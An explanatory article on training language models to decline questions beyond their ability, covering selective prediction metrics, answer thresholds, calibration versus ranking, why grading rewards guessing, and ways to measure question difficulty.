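# Training language models to decline questions beyond their capabilities, using task difficulty and model confidence

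## Answering, abstaining and deferring: the basic ideas

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It usually answers a factual question even when nothing in its training supports an answer, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is to train the model to answer only the questions it is likely to get right and decline the rest. Methods for doing this use the difficulty of the question and the model's confidence in its answer.

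In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The model had three options. It could answer, as it did. It could abstain, meaning give no answer and say so, for example with "I don't know". If the system allowed it, the model could also defer, meaning pass the question to another model or to a person. A wrong birthday matters little, but Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, are concerned with finance, healthcare and law, where a mistake is far worse than handing the case to a human.

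Researchers disagree on what counts as abstaining, so the same replies can yield different abstention rates under different graders. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, treat abstaining as a spectrum that includes half-answers such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, accept only the exact string "IDK". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a widely used test, uses a second language model as a judge, which also accepts replies that point out a fault in the question.

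### Three reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues divide the reasons for abstaining into problems with the question, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values. The birthday question is an example of a knowledge gap, because it has a definite answer that DeepSeek-V3 could not produce. If a question omits a necessary fact or rests on a false premise, the problem is in the question, and no model, however capable, can answer it as it stands. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may be able to answer, but its developers trained it to refuse because the answer could cause harm.

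Only the limit on knowledge and skill varies from model to model. A question with a false premise is unanswerable for any model, but a mathematics problem far beyond a small model may be routine for a large one. There is therefore no fixed list of difficult questions that every model should learn to decline.

Benchmarks often don't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that are too hard for the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench divides its questions into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for answerable questions beyond the model's ability, such as very hard mathematics problems. A model that sensibly abstains on such a problem will look overcautious on that benchmark.

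### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Selective prediction means answering only the questions that the model is likely to get right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) formally defined its two basic quantities in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that receives 100 questions, answers 70 and gets 7 of those wrong has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 10%.

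Coverage and selective risk are not very informative on their own. A model that always abstains makes no mistakes, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, because the number of answered questions in the denominator is zero. If a model always answers, it has full coverage and its selective risk equals its ordinary error rate.

Most systems operate between these extremes by giving each answer a confidence score and releasing only the answers that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cutoff changes. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew this curve for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The classifier mislabelled about 29% of all the pictures,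 but only about 6% of the half on which it was most confident. A perfect confidence score would have given no errors up to a coverage of 71%.

Researchers compare whole curves using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. They sort the answers from most to least confident, calculate the selective risk after each one, and average these risks. Suppose a model gives five answers which, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

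| Answers released | Last one released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The average of the last column is about 0.197. If the same five answers were in the best possible order, with the three right ones first, the area would be 0.13. In the worst order, it would be about 0.71. Even the best order cannot bring the area to zero, because two of the answers are wrong. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the best achievable area and report the excess, which is about 0.067 here. Without that correction, a model can improve its AURC by making fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at identifying them.

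Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three of the five answers above are right and two are wrong, which gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports similar values, from 0.73 to 0.86, when the confidence score is the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer, even for a model with only one billion parameters.

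Answer confidence is much worse at identifying questions that have no answer than at identifying wrong answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the models' answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. The samples were small, about 150 questions of each kind per model, so the individual figures are imprecise. On a larger set of real questions from Reddit users, the same kind of classifier identified questions with false premises with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. A cutoff on answer confidence can therefore be a reasonable filter for questions beyond a model's capability and still let through most questions with false premises.

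### The answer threshold

A risk-coverage curve sets out the available trade-offs without settling which one to take. For that, someone has to put a price on mistakes. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and an abstention earn 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p is greater than L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives

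p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average. One with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the model should abstain. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

The same rule appears with different numbers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use penalties of 1, 3 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also show that partial credit for abstaining can replace the penalty for errors. For example, if "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is again 0.75. Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one, so the expected score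 is p − τ and the threshold is τ. Such rules can also serve as rewards in training.

The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener trace it to two papers by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970. The papers worked out the best policy for a classifier that may reject an input, assuming the underlying probabilities are fully known. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with the version that assigns a penalty to each outcome, and presents two others. One maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk within a set limit. The other minimizes selective risk at a fixed coverage, which suits an office whose staff can review only a limited number of rejected cases a day.

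The same calculation applies to deferring. If L = 4 again, a human expert would be right 95% of the time, and consulting the expert deducts 0.25 points, then deferring is worth 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.5 points. The model should now answer only when its own expected score exceeds 0.5, which requires p above 0.9. Access to an accurate expert for a small deduction therefore raises the threshold for answering, here from 0.8 to 0.9.

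Models have something like a threshold even when nobody states one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By the formula, that cutoff would be correct if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63 points, which is less than a right answer earns and lower than most people would choose for medical advice.

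### Calibration and ranking

The threshold applies to the true probability that an answer is correct, but a system can only estimate that probability. The estimate can be wrong in two separate ways.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct are correct. Luo and colleagues note that, with perfect calibration, a confidence cutoff of 0.8 keeps the error rate on the released answers below 20%. Ranking, which the AUROC measures, is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, and a model can be good at either calibration or ranking without being good at the other.

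Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for selecting which answers to release, because right and wrong answers get the same score. Its AUROC is 0.5, and any cutoff releases either all 100 answers or none. Model B assigns 99% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 95% to each of its 40 wrong ones. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because none of its answers at 95% are correct.

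With a threshold of 0.8, Model A abstains on every question and scores 0, while Model B answers every question and scores 60 − 160 = −100. Model B is still more useful, because raising its cutoff to 97% brings its score to 60, the maximum possible with 60 right answers. No cutoff gives Model A a score above 0.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Terven and colleagues take 500 questions with known answers and fit a curve that converts the model's raw scores into probabilities. Such a curve rescales the scores without changing their order, so it could fix Model B but would not help Model A. Geifman and colleagues focus on ranking largely because good calibration methods already exist.

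Some common measures mix the two. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Model A gets 0.24 and Model B gets 0.36, so Model A scores better even though its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

People use the word "calibrated" in more than one sense. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow for the result that, if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, its highest class probability is the best possible score for deciding what to reject. That result requires the probability to be right for each individual input. Model A isn't quite a counterexample, because its 60% is right only as an average over all inputs.

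### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Two kinds of training can teach a model to make these decisions. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on questions paired with desired replies, adjusting its weights to make those replies more probable. To teach abstention, they make "I don't know" the desired reply to some questions. Wen and colleagues describe one dataset whose makers replaced the model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know."

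In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies instead of copying examples. It generates several replies to each question, a scoring rule gives each reply a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward replies more likely. Training aims to maximise expected reward, so the relative rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine which behaviour it favours.

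## Why models answer questions they get wrong

With each round of improvement in the early 2020s, language models gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers to questions that earlier models had not answered. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) documented this change in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. All of those models are now obsolete, but the study introduced much of the vocabulary for relating abstention to difficulty.

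Ten of the models are from OpenAI's GPT series, ranging from GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-4. Ten are Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve are BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some are "raw" models, trained only to predict text. The others are "shaped-up" models, trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. In three LLaMA pairs and six BLOOM pairs, a raw model and a shaped-up model share the same original training and differ only in the shaping, so comparing them isolates its effect.

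### Putting questions on a human scale of difficulty

The researchers used five benchmarks: 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits, 1,570 anagrams, 2,341 questions about the largest city within some distance of another city, about 1,500 multiple-choice science questions, and 730 practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They asked the models every question in 15 natural wordings and graded the answers, about 4.2 million in total, with pattern-matching rules.

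Each answer was correct, avoidant or incorrect. The avoidant category is wider than abstention. It includes "I don't know" and refusals on ethical grounds, but also text that doesn't respond to the question, such as an irrelevant continuation of the prompt.

To compare difficulty across the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues asked people how likely they thought a person was to fail various questions. They then looked for a countable feature that followed those expectations. They used the number of carries for additions, the number of letters for anagrams, and the city's obscurity for questions about cities. The science questions already had human difficulty ratings. They used a logistic (S-shaped) curve to convert each feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail.

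Adding 24427 and 7120, for example, takes one carry, in the thousands column, and scores 35.25. Adding 47309068053 and 95464 takes three carries and scores 65.04. The paper's third example, a 22-digit number plus a 20-digit number, takes nine carries and scores 98.67. With k standing for the number of carries, all three scores fit the curve

difficulty = 100 / (1 + e^(1.222 − 0.614k)).

Each extra carry therefore multiplies the expected odds of failure by about 1.85. The same curve gives a sum with no carries a score of about 23, which seems high for the easiest kind of addition. These are expectations, not measured failure rates, and the authors warn against reading much into small differences.

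### What scaling and instruction training changed

Larger and shaped-up models gave more correct answers. In nearly every case, models were correct less often as questions got harder for people, so people's expectations help predict where a model will fail.

Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on any benchmark, after a deduction for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

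Meanwhile, wrong answers replaced avoidance. In the GPT series, avoidance fell steeply from GPT-3 ada to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Much of the lost avoidance was worthless as abstention, because a raw model that drifts off topic has not detected a limit on its knowledge. The avoidant replies of shaped-up models more often included an admission of not knowing, which the authors count as progress, but there were too few of them to offset the overall decline. The change still matters to users, because a wrong sum looks just like a right one and is therefore harder to notice than irrelevant text.

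To track this shift, Zhou and colleagues took the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculated the share on which it gave a wrong answer:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect).

Answering a question wrongly instead of declining it has been called ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. It is measured as the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or avoids. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, avoids 10 and gets 30 wrong, its score is 30/40, or 75%. If it had avoided 30 and got 10 wrong, the score would be 25%. Because the measure ignores correct answers, it can be alarmingly high even for a very good model. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong scores 100%, although its selective risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) is only 5%. Among the models in the study,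 the proportion rose considerably with scale.

Models rarely avoided more questions as difficulty increased, as they would if avoidance reflected the limits of their ability. A few showed weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty on some benchmarks. In other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing. People, by contrast, tend to avoid problems beyond their ability, according to Lexin Zhou in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València news release about the study.

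The researchers looked for what they call a safe operating area, a range of difficulty in which a model either answers correctly or abstains. A model would have one if it never failed easy questions or always declined very hard ones. They found neither pattern, apart from narrow exceptions such as GPT-4's results on easier science questions. Bad phrasing did not explain the failure. Shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording than raw ones but still somewhat sensitive at every level of difficulty, and certain prompts that reduced errors on hard questions increased them on easy ones.

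### People as a second check

Wrong answers would do less harm if users caught them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to mark each as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was marking an incorrect output as correct.

Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, typically between 10% and 40% of the time, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. The rate was low enough for a safe operating area only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. On other tasks, people could tell that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer, even though they had the option of saying they were unsure.

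José Hernández-Orallo, one of the authors, concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models." That claim is broader than the experiment supports, because the participants were mostly non-experts recruited through a paid survey website. A chemist checking chemistry answers might do much better. But many chatbot users are not experts in what they ask about, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes how they still miss convincing false answers.

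### The proposal to train on human expectations

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding two penalties to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The first would apply to errors that do not match how difficult people find the task. Ideally, a model would succeed on everything up to some level of difficulty and fail only beyond it, so that a user could predict where it will fail. The second would apply to wrong outputs that people are likely to accept as right.

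Both need large collections of people's difficulty expectations and of their attempts to check model outputs, and little of this data exists. The authors propose gathering it and using it to train AI supervisors, which could then judge far more outputs than people can. The goal would be "the right level of avoidance", whereas earlier work tried to eliminate evasive replies. Futurism reported a simpler version from Hernández-Orallo, which is to set a threshold and have the chatbot say "no, I don't know" when the question is challenging.

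The paper gives no formula for the new loss and trains no model with it. The loss could also reward a model for getting worse at hard questions, since that would make its errors more predictable. And a model that reliably solves problems most people find impossible has no reason to decline them. How hard people find a question is more useful as a warning when the model's own confidence is unavailable or unreliable, which is the use Zhou and colleagues emphasise. Later methods combine difficulty and confidence, for instance by using a confidence threshold that depends on difficulty.

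### Newer models

The study has other limits besides its non-expert participants. The participants' expectations push some benchmarks towards the top of the difficulty scale. For example, naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 91.66. The authors also did not know how often real users use each of the 15 phrasings. Most importantly, they did not test models that use tools such as search engines, or reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

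To help fill this gap, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1%, the two o1 models often worked for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such failures occurred.

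Better figures come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran six models on it for their 2026 paper, without telling the models how wrong answers would be scored. Their published scores are enough to calculate the measure Zhou and colleagues used.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong / (no answer + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
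| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

The last column of the first four rows may be off by a few points because it is calculated from rounded scores, but the models still differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never declined, while GPT-5-mini answered the fewest correctly and declined most questions. So by early 2026, the steady decline in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues recorded was no longer a general rule. These results cannot show whether any of the six models has a safe operating area, because SimpleQA does not grade its questions by how hard they are for humans.

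Language models have become less sensitive to wording, but it still affects their answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on paraphrased questions. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but even these often changed their answers when a question was reworded. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model, yet its performance dropped by 18.3% after subtle changes to its instructions. Some of those changes added or altered requirements, which probably made the tasks harder, so wording likely explains only part of the drop.

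### Where the wrong answers come from

Zhou and colleagues describe what happened and only speculate about the reasons. Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation, with one part for each stage of training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and sorting given statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. The two error rates are then linked by

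generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. If the model can do no better than chance at sorting, its sorting error is one half, and the formula says that nearly everything it generates on the subject will be false.

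To estimate how many facts are like this, the paper adapts an idea of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

Other errors arise because a model represents its input badly. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the single D. Processing text in chunks may be one reason Zhou and colleagues found errors on questions that people consider trivial.

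A model can learn to abstain in its later training, so none of this makes wrong answers inevitable. However, models often do not learn to abstain, for reasons explained next.

### How grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so the answer threshold is zero and guessing always raises the expected score. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing earns about 10 points and "I don't know" earns none.

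Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks grade this way. The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

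Benchmark scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and which version to release. Judging by accuracy alone could lead developers to choose the wrong model. On SimpleQA, o4-mini has an accuracy of 20.6%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how a technique that reduces errors affects scores. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the technique, but it improved the scores of all four large models when each wrong answer was penalized by one point.

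One proposed remedy, called an open rubric, is to keep the existing benchmarks but state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model has information about the penalty for a mistake. With a rubric stating that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had been declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong.

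### Objections to the incentive explanation

The main weakness is the lack of evidence that accuracy-based scoring causes models to hallucinate. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The 2026 experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that a model can guess more when instructed to, but they do not compare models whose developers followed different scoring rules. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the 2025 paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

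A rival explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use. People compare replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention would not remove it. But training on human preferences may not be necessary to produce the effect. The shaped-up BLOOM models in the study by Zhou and colleagues were fine-tuned only on examples of many tasks, and they too avoided fewer questions than their base versions. Learning from examples that nearly always contain an answer may be enough to teach a model to answer.

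Telling models that wrong answers will be penalized reduces guessing, but not enough, which suggests that they don't guess only because tests reward it. When Kalai and colleagues announced scoring equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four large models scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule. Incentives could still explain this, since models trained for penalty-free tests have had little practice with penalties. Either way, a better scoring rule works only if the model can estimate whether it is right.

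A more practical objection is that users almost never state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude. "Sometime in autumn" would be a useful and honest reply about Kalai's birthday, but a grader that accepts only a date would give it no credit. They are less convinced that search tools and larger models will solve the problem, because some questions have no findable answer and accuracy scoring rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing.

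The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarks that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading, and that penalising errors is an old method. They add the argument that the prominent benchmarks themselves should change, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing.

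Companies may have commercial reasons not to train models to decline questions. Engadget suggested that a chatbot that often says "I don't know" would seem less advanced and earn less money. That is a guess about customers, and at least two companies have released such models anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 declined 33%.

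## Measuring how hard a question is, for people and for the model

To train a model to decline questions beyond its ability, developers need to know which questions those are. Many benchmarks already carry difficulty labels. MATH sorts its competition problems into five levels, and experts rated the questions in GPQA. Such labels are expensive to collect, and as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, they mainly reflect what people find hard, which may not be what current models get wrong.

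Researchers have several other ways to measure difficulty, and they usually compare them by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Fitting difficulty to test results

The simplest measure of human difficulty is the share of people who fail a question, but that share depends on who took the test. A problem that half the entrants solve in a contest for younger pupils is much easier than one that half the entrants solve in an elite tournament. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

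P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Suppose that everyone in the pupils' contest has ability −1 and everyone in the elite tournament has ability +1. If half of each group solves the problem it is given, the pupils' problem has difficulty −1 and the tournament problem has difficulty +1, even though the success rates are identical. If the groups swapped problems, the formula predicts that the elite entrants would solve the pupils' problem 88% of the time and the pupils would solve the tournament problem 12% of the time.

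In reality nobody knows the abilities in advance, so fitting software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results at once. Multiple-choice tests need one more term, because people sometimes guess correctly. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, use

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where c is the chance of a lucky guess. With five options c is 0.2, and the pupils' 12% becomes about 30%.

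Ding and colleagues applied this to almost 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, which publish the percentage of students who solved each one. They rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Working out how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes, if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other takes 30, has a difficulty of 0.134. Finding the largest number of different integers in a 16 × 16 table whose rows and columns each contain at most four different integers has a difficulty of 0.784. For programming problems and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a rating system for players whose skill changes over time, and treated each attempt as a match between the person and the problem.

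The test-takers can also be language models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. The Qwen 3 models were not among them, yet their accuracy fell steadily as the fitted difficulty rose. Results from many models can therefore roughly predict which questions a new one is more likely to get wrong. But the Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty, which puts the questions in the same order for every test-taker, so it cannot capture a language model's particular strengths and weaknesses, such as being good at chemistry and bad at arithmetic.

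### What people expect a model to get right

Zhou and colleagues built their 0-to-100 scale from people's guesses about how often other people would fail. People also form expectations about the models, often after seeing only a few answers.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of whether and how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing one of its answers. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to prompt a change.

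BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether people would revise their estimates, which suggests that people generalise in fairly regular ways. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual results of eight models. They assumed that a user relies on a model only when the user's belief that it will be right exceeds the answer threshold. Beliefs about GPT-4 were the most accurate of the eight at a threshold of 50%, with a score of 0.569, but the least accurate at 99%, with a score of 0.379. Beliefs about Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold.

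That last gap is small and all eight models are now obsolete, but the mechanism should still apply to newer models. When a model answers more questions correctly, people have more reason to trust it on the questions it will get wrong. In one example from the paper, Llama-2 70B answered a question about saving and consumption correctly, then evaluated a short arithmetic expression incorrectly. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

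Part of the problem is that people judge AI as they would a person. In lab experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) found that people draw strong conclusions about an AI's overall ability when it fails at something easy for humans or succeeds at something hard for them. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. People's expectations are therefore a good way to predict which errors will surprise them, but they don't reliably indicate which errors a model will make.

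### Asking a language model to rate difficulty

The cheapest way to label a question is to ask a language model how hard it is. Unfortunately, the ratings are not very good.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In separate requests, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185, and most of it came from the top of the scale.

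| Model's difficulty rating | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% |

The models are more likely to be wrong on questions they rate 8, but no less likely to be wrong on questions they rate 2 than on those they rate 6. By Akimitsu's figures, if the models had abstained whenever their rating fell in the top band, coverage would have dropped to 83% and selective risk would have improved only from 40% to about 35%. They would have answered 38% of the declined questions correctly. These figures pool models that may use the scale differently, so a single model's ratings could work somewhat better.

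Akimitsu also made a second version of every problem by adding an irrelevant passage. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average. The drop in the ratings could be chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings did not rise when the problems became harder for the models.

Models are not much better at judging what students find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had answered, including 667 from the US medical licensing exam. The average rank correlation with student difficulty was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. GPT-5's figure rose to 0.47 when it rated the questions from the viewpoints of weak, average and strong students and the ratings were averaged. Li and colleagues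 attribute the gain to averaging out noise, because the models could not really play a weak student and scored almost as well as before when told to answer as one.

The same ratings predicted the models' own errors with an average AUROC of 0.56 (0.67 for GPT-5). Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection, which seems too strong. Their prompt asked about difficulty for students and supplied the correct answer, so it did not test whether a model can predict its own errors when asked directly.

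More capable models may be worse at rating difficulty, because nearly every question is easy for them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1's ratings agreed best with the real difficulty of reading and writing questions, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same bias in ten models on 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil.

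### Counting a model's own successes

A more direct approach is to let the model try. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The success rate is the probability of a right answer, and researchers estimate it by sampling K answers and counting:

estimated success rate = number of correct answers / K.

If the true rate is s, the standard error of this estimate is

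√(s(1 − s) / K).

With K = 10 samples and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. The estimate will fall between 0.34 and 0.66 roughly two times in three. Five samples give a standard error of 0.22, and fifty give 0.07. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

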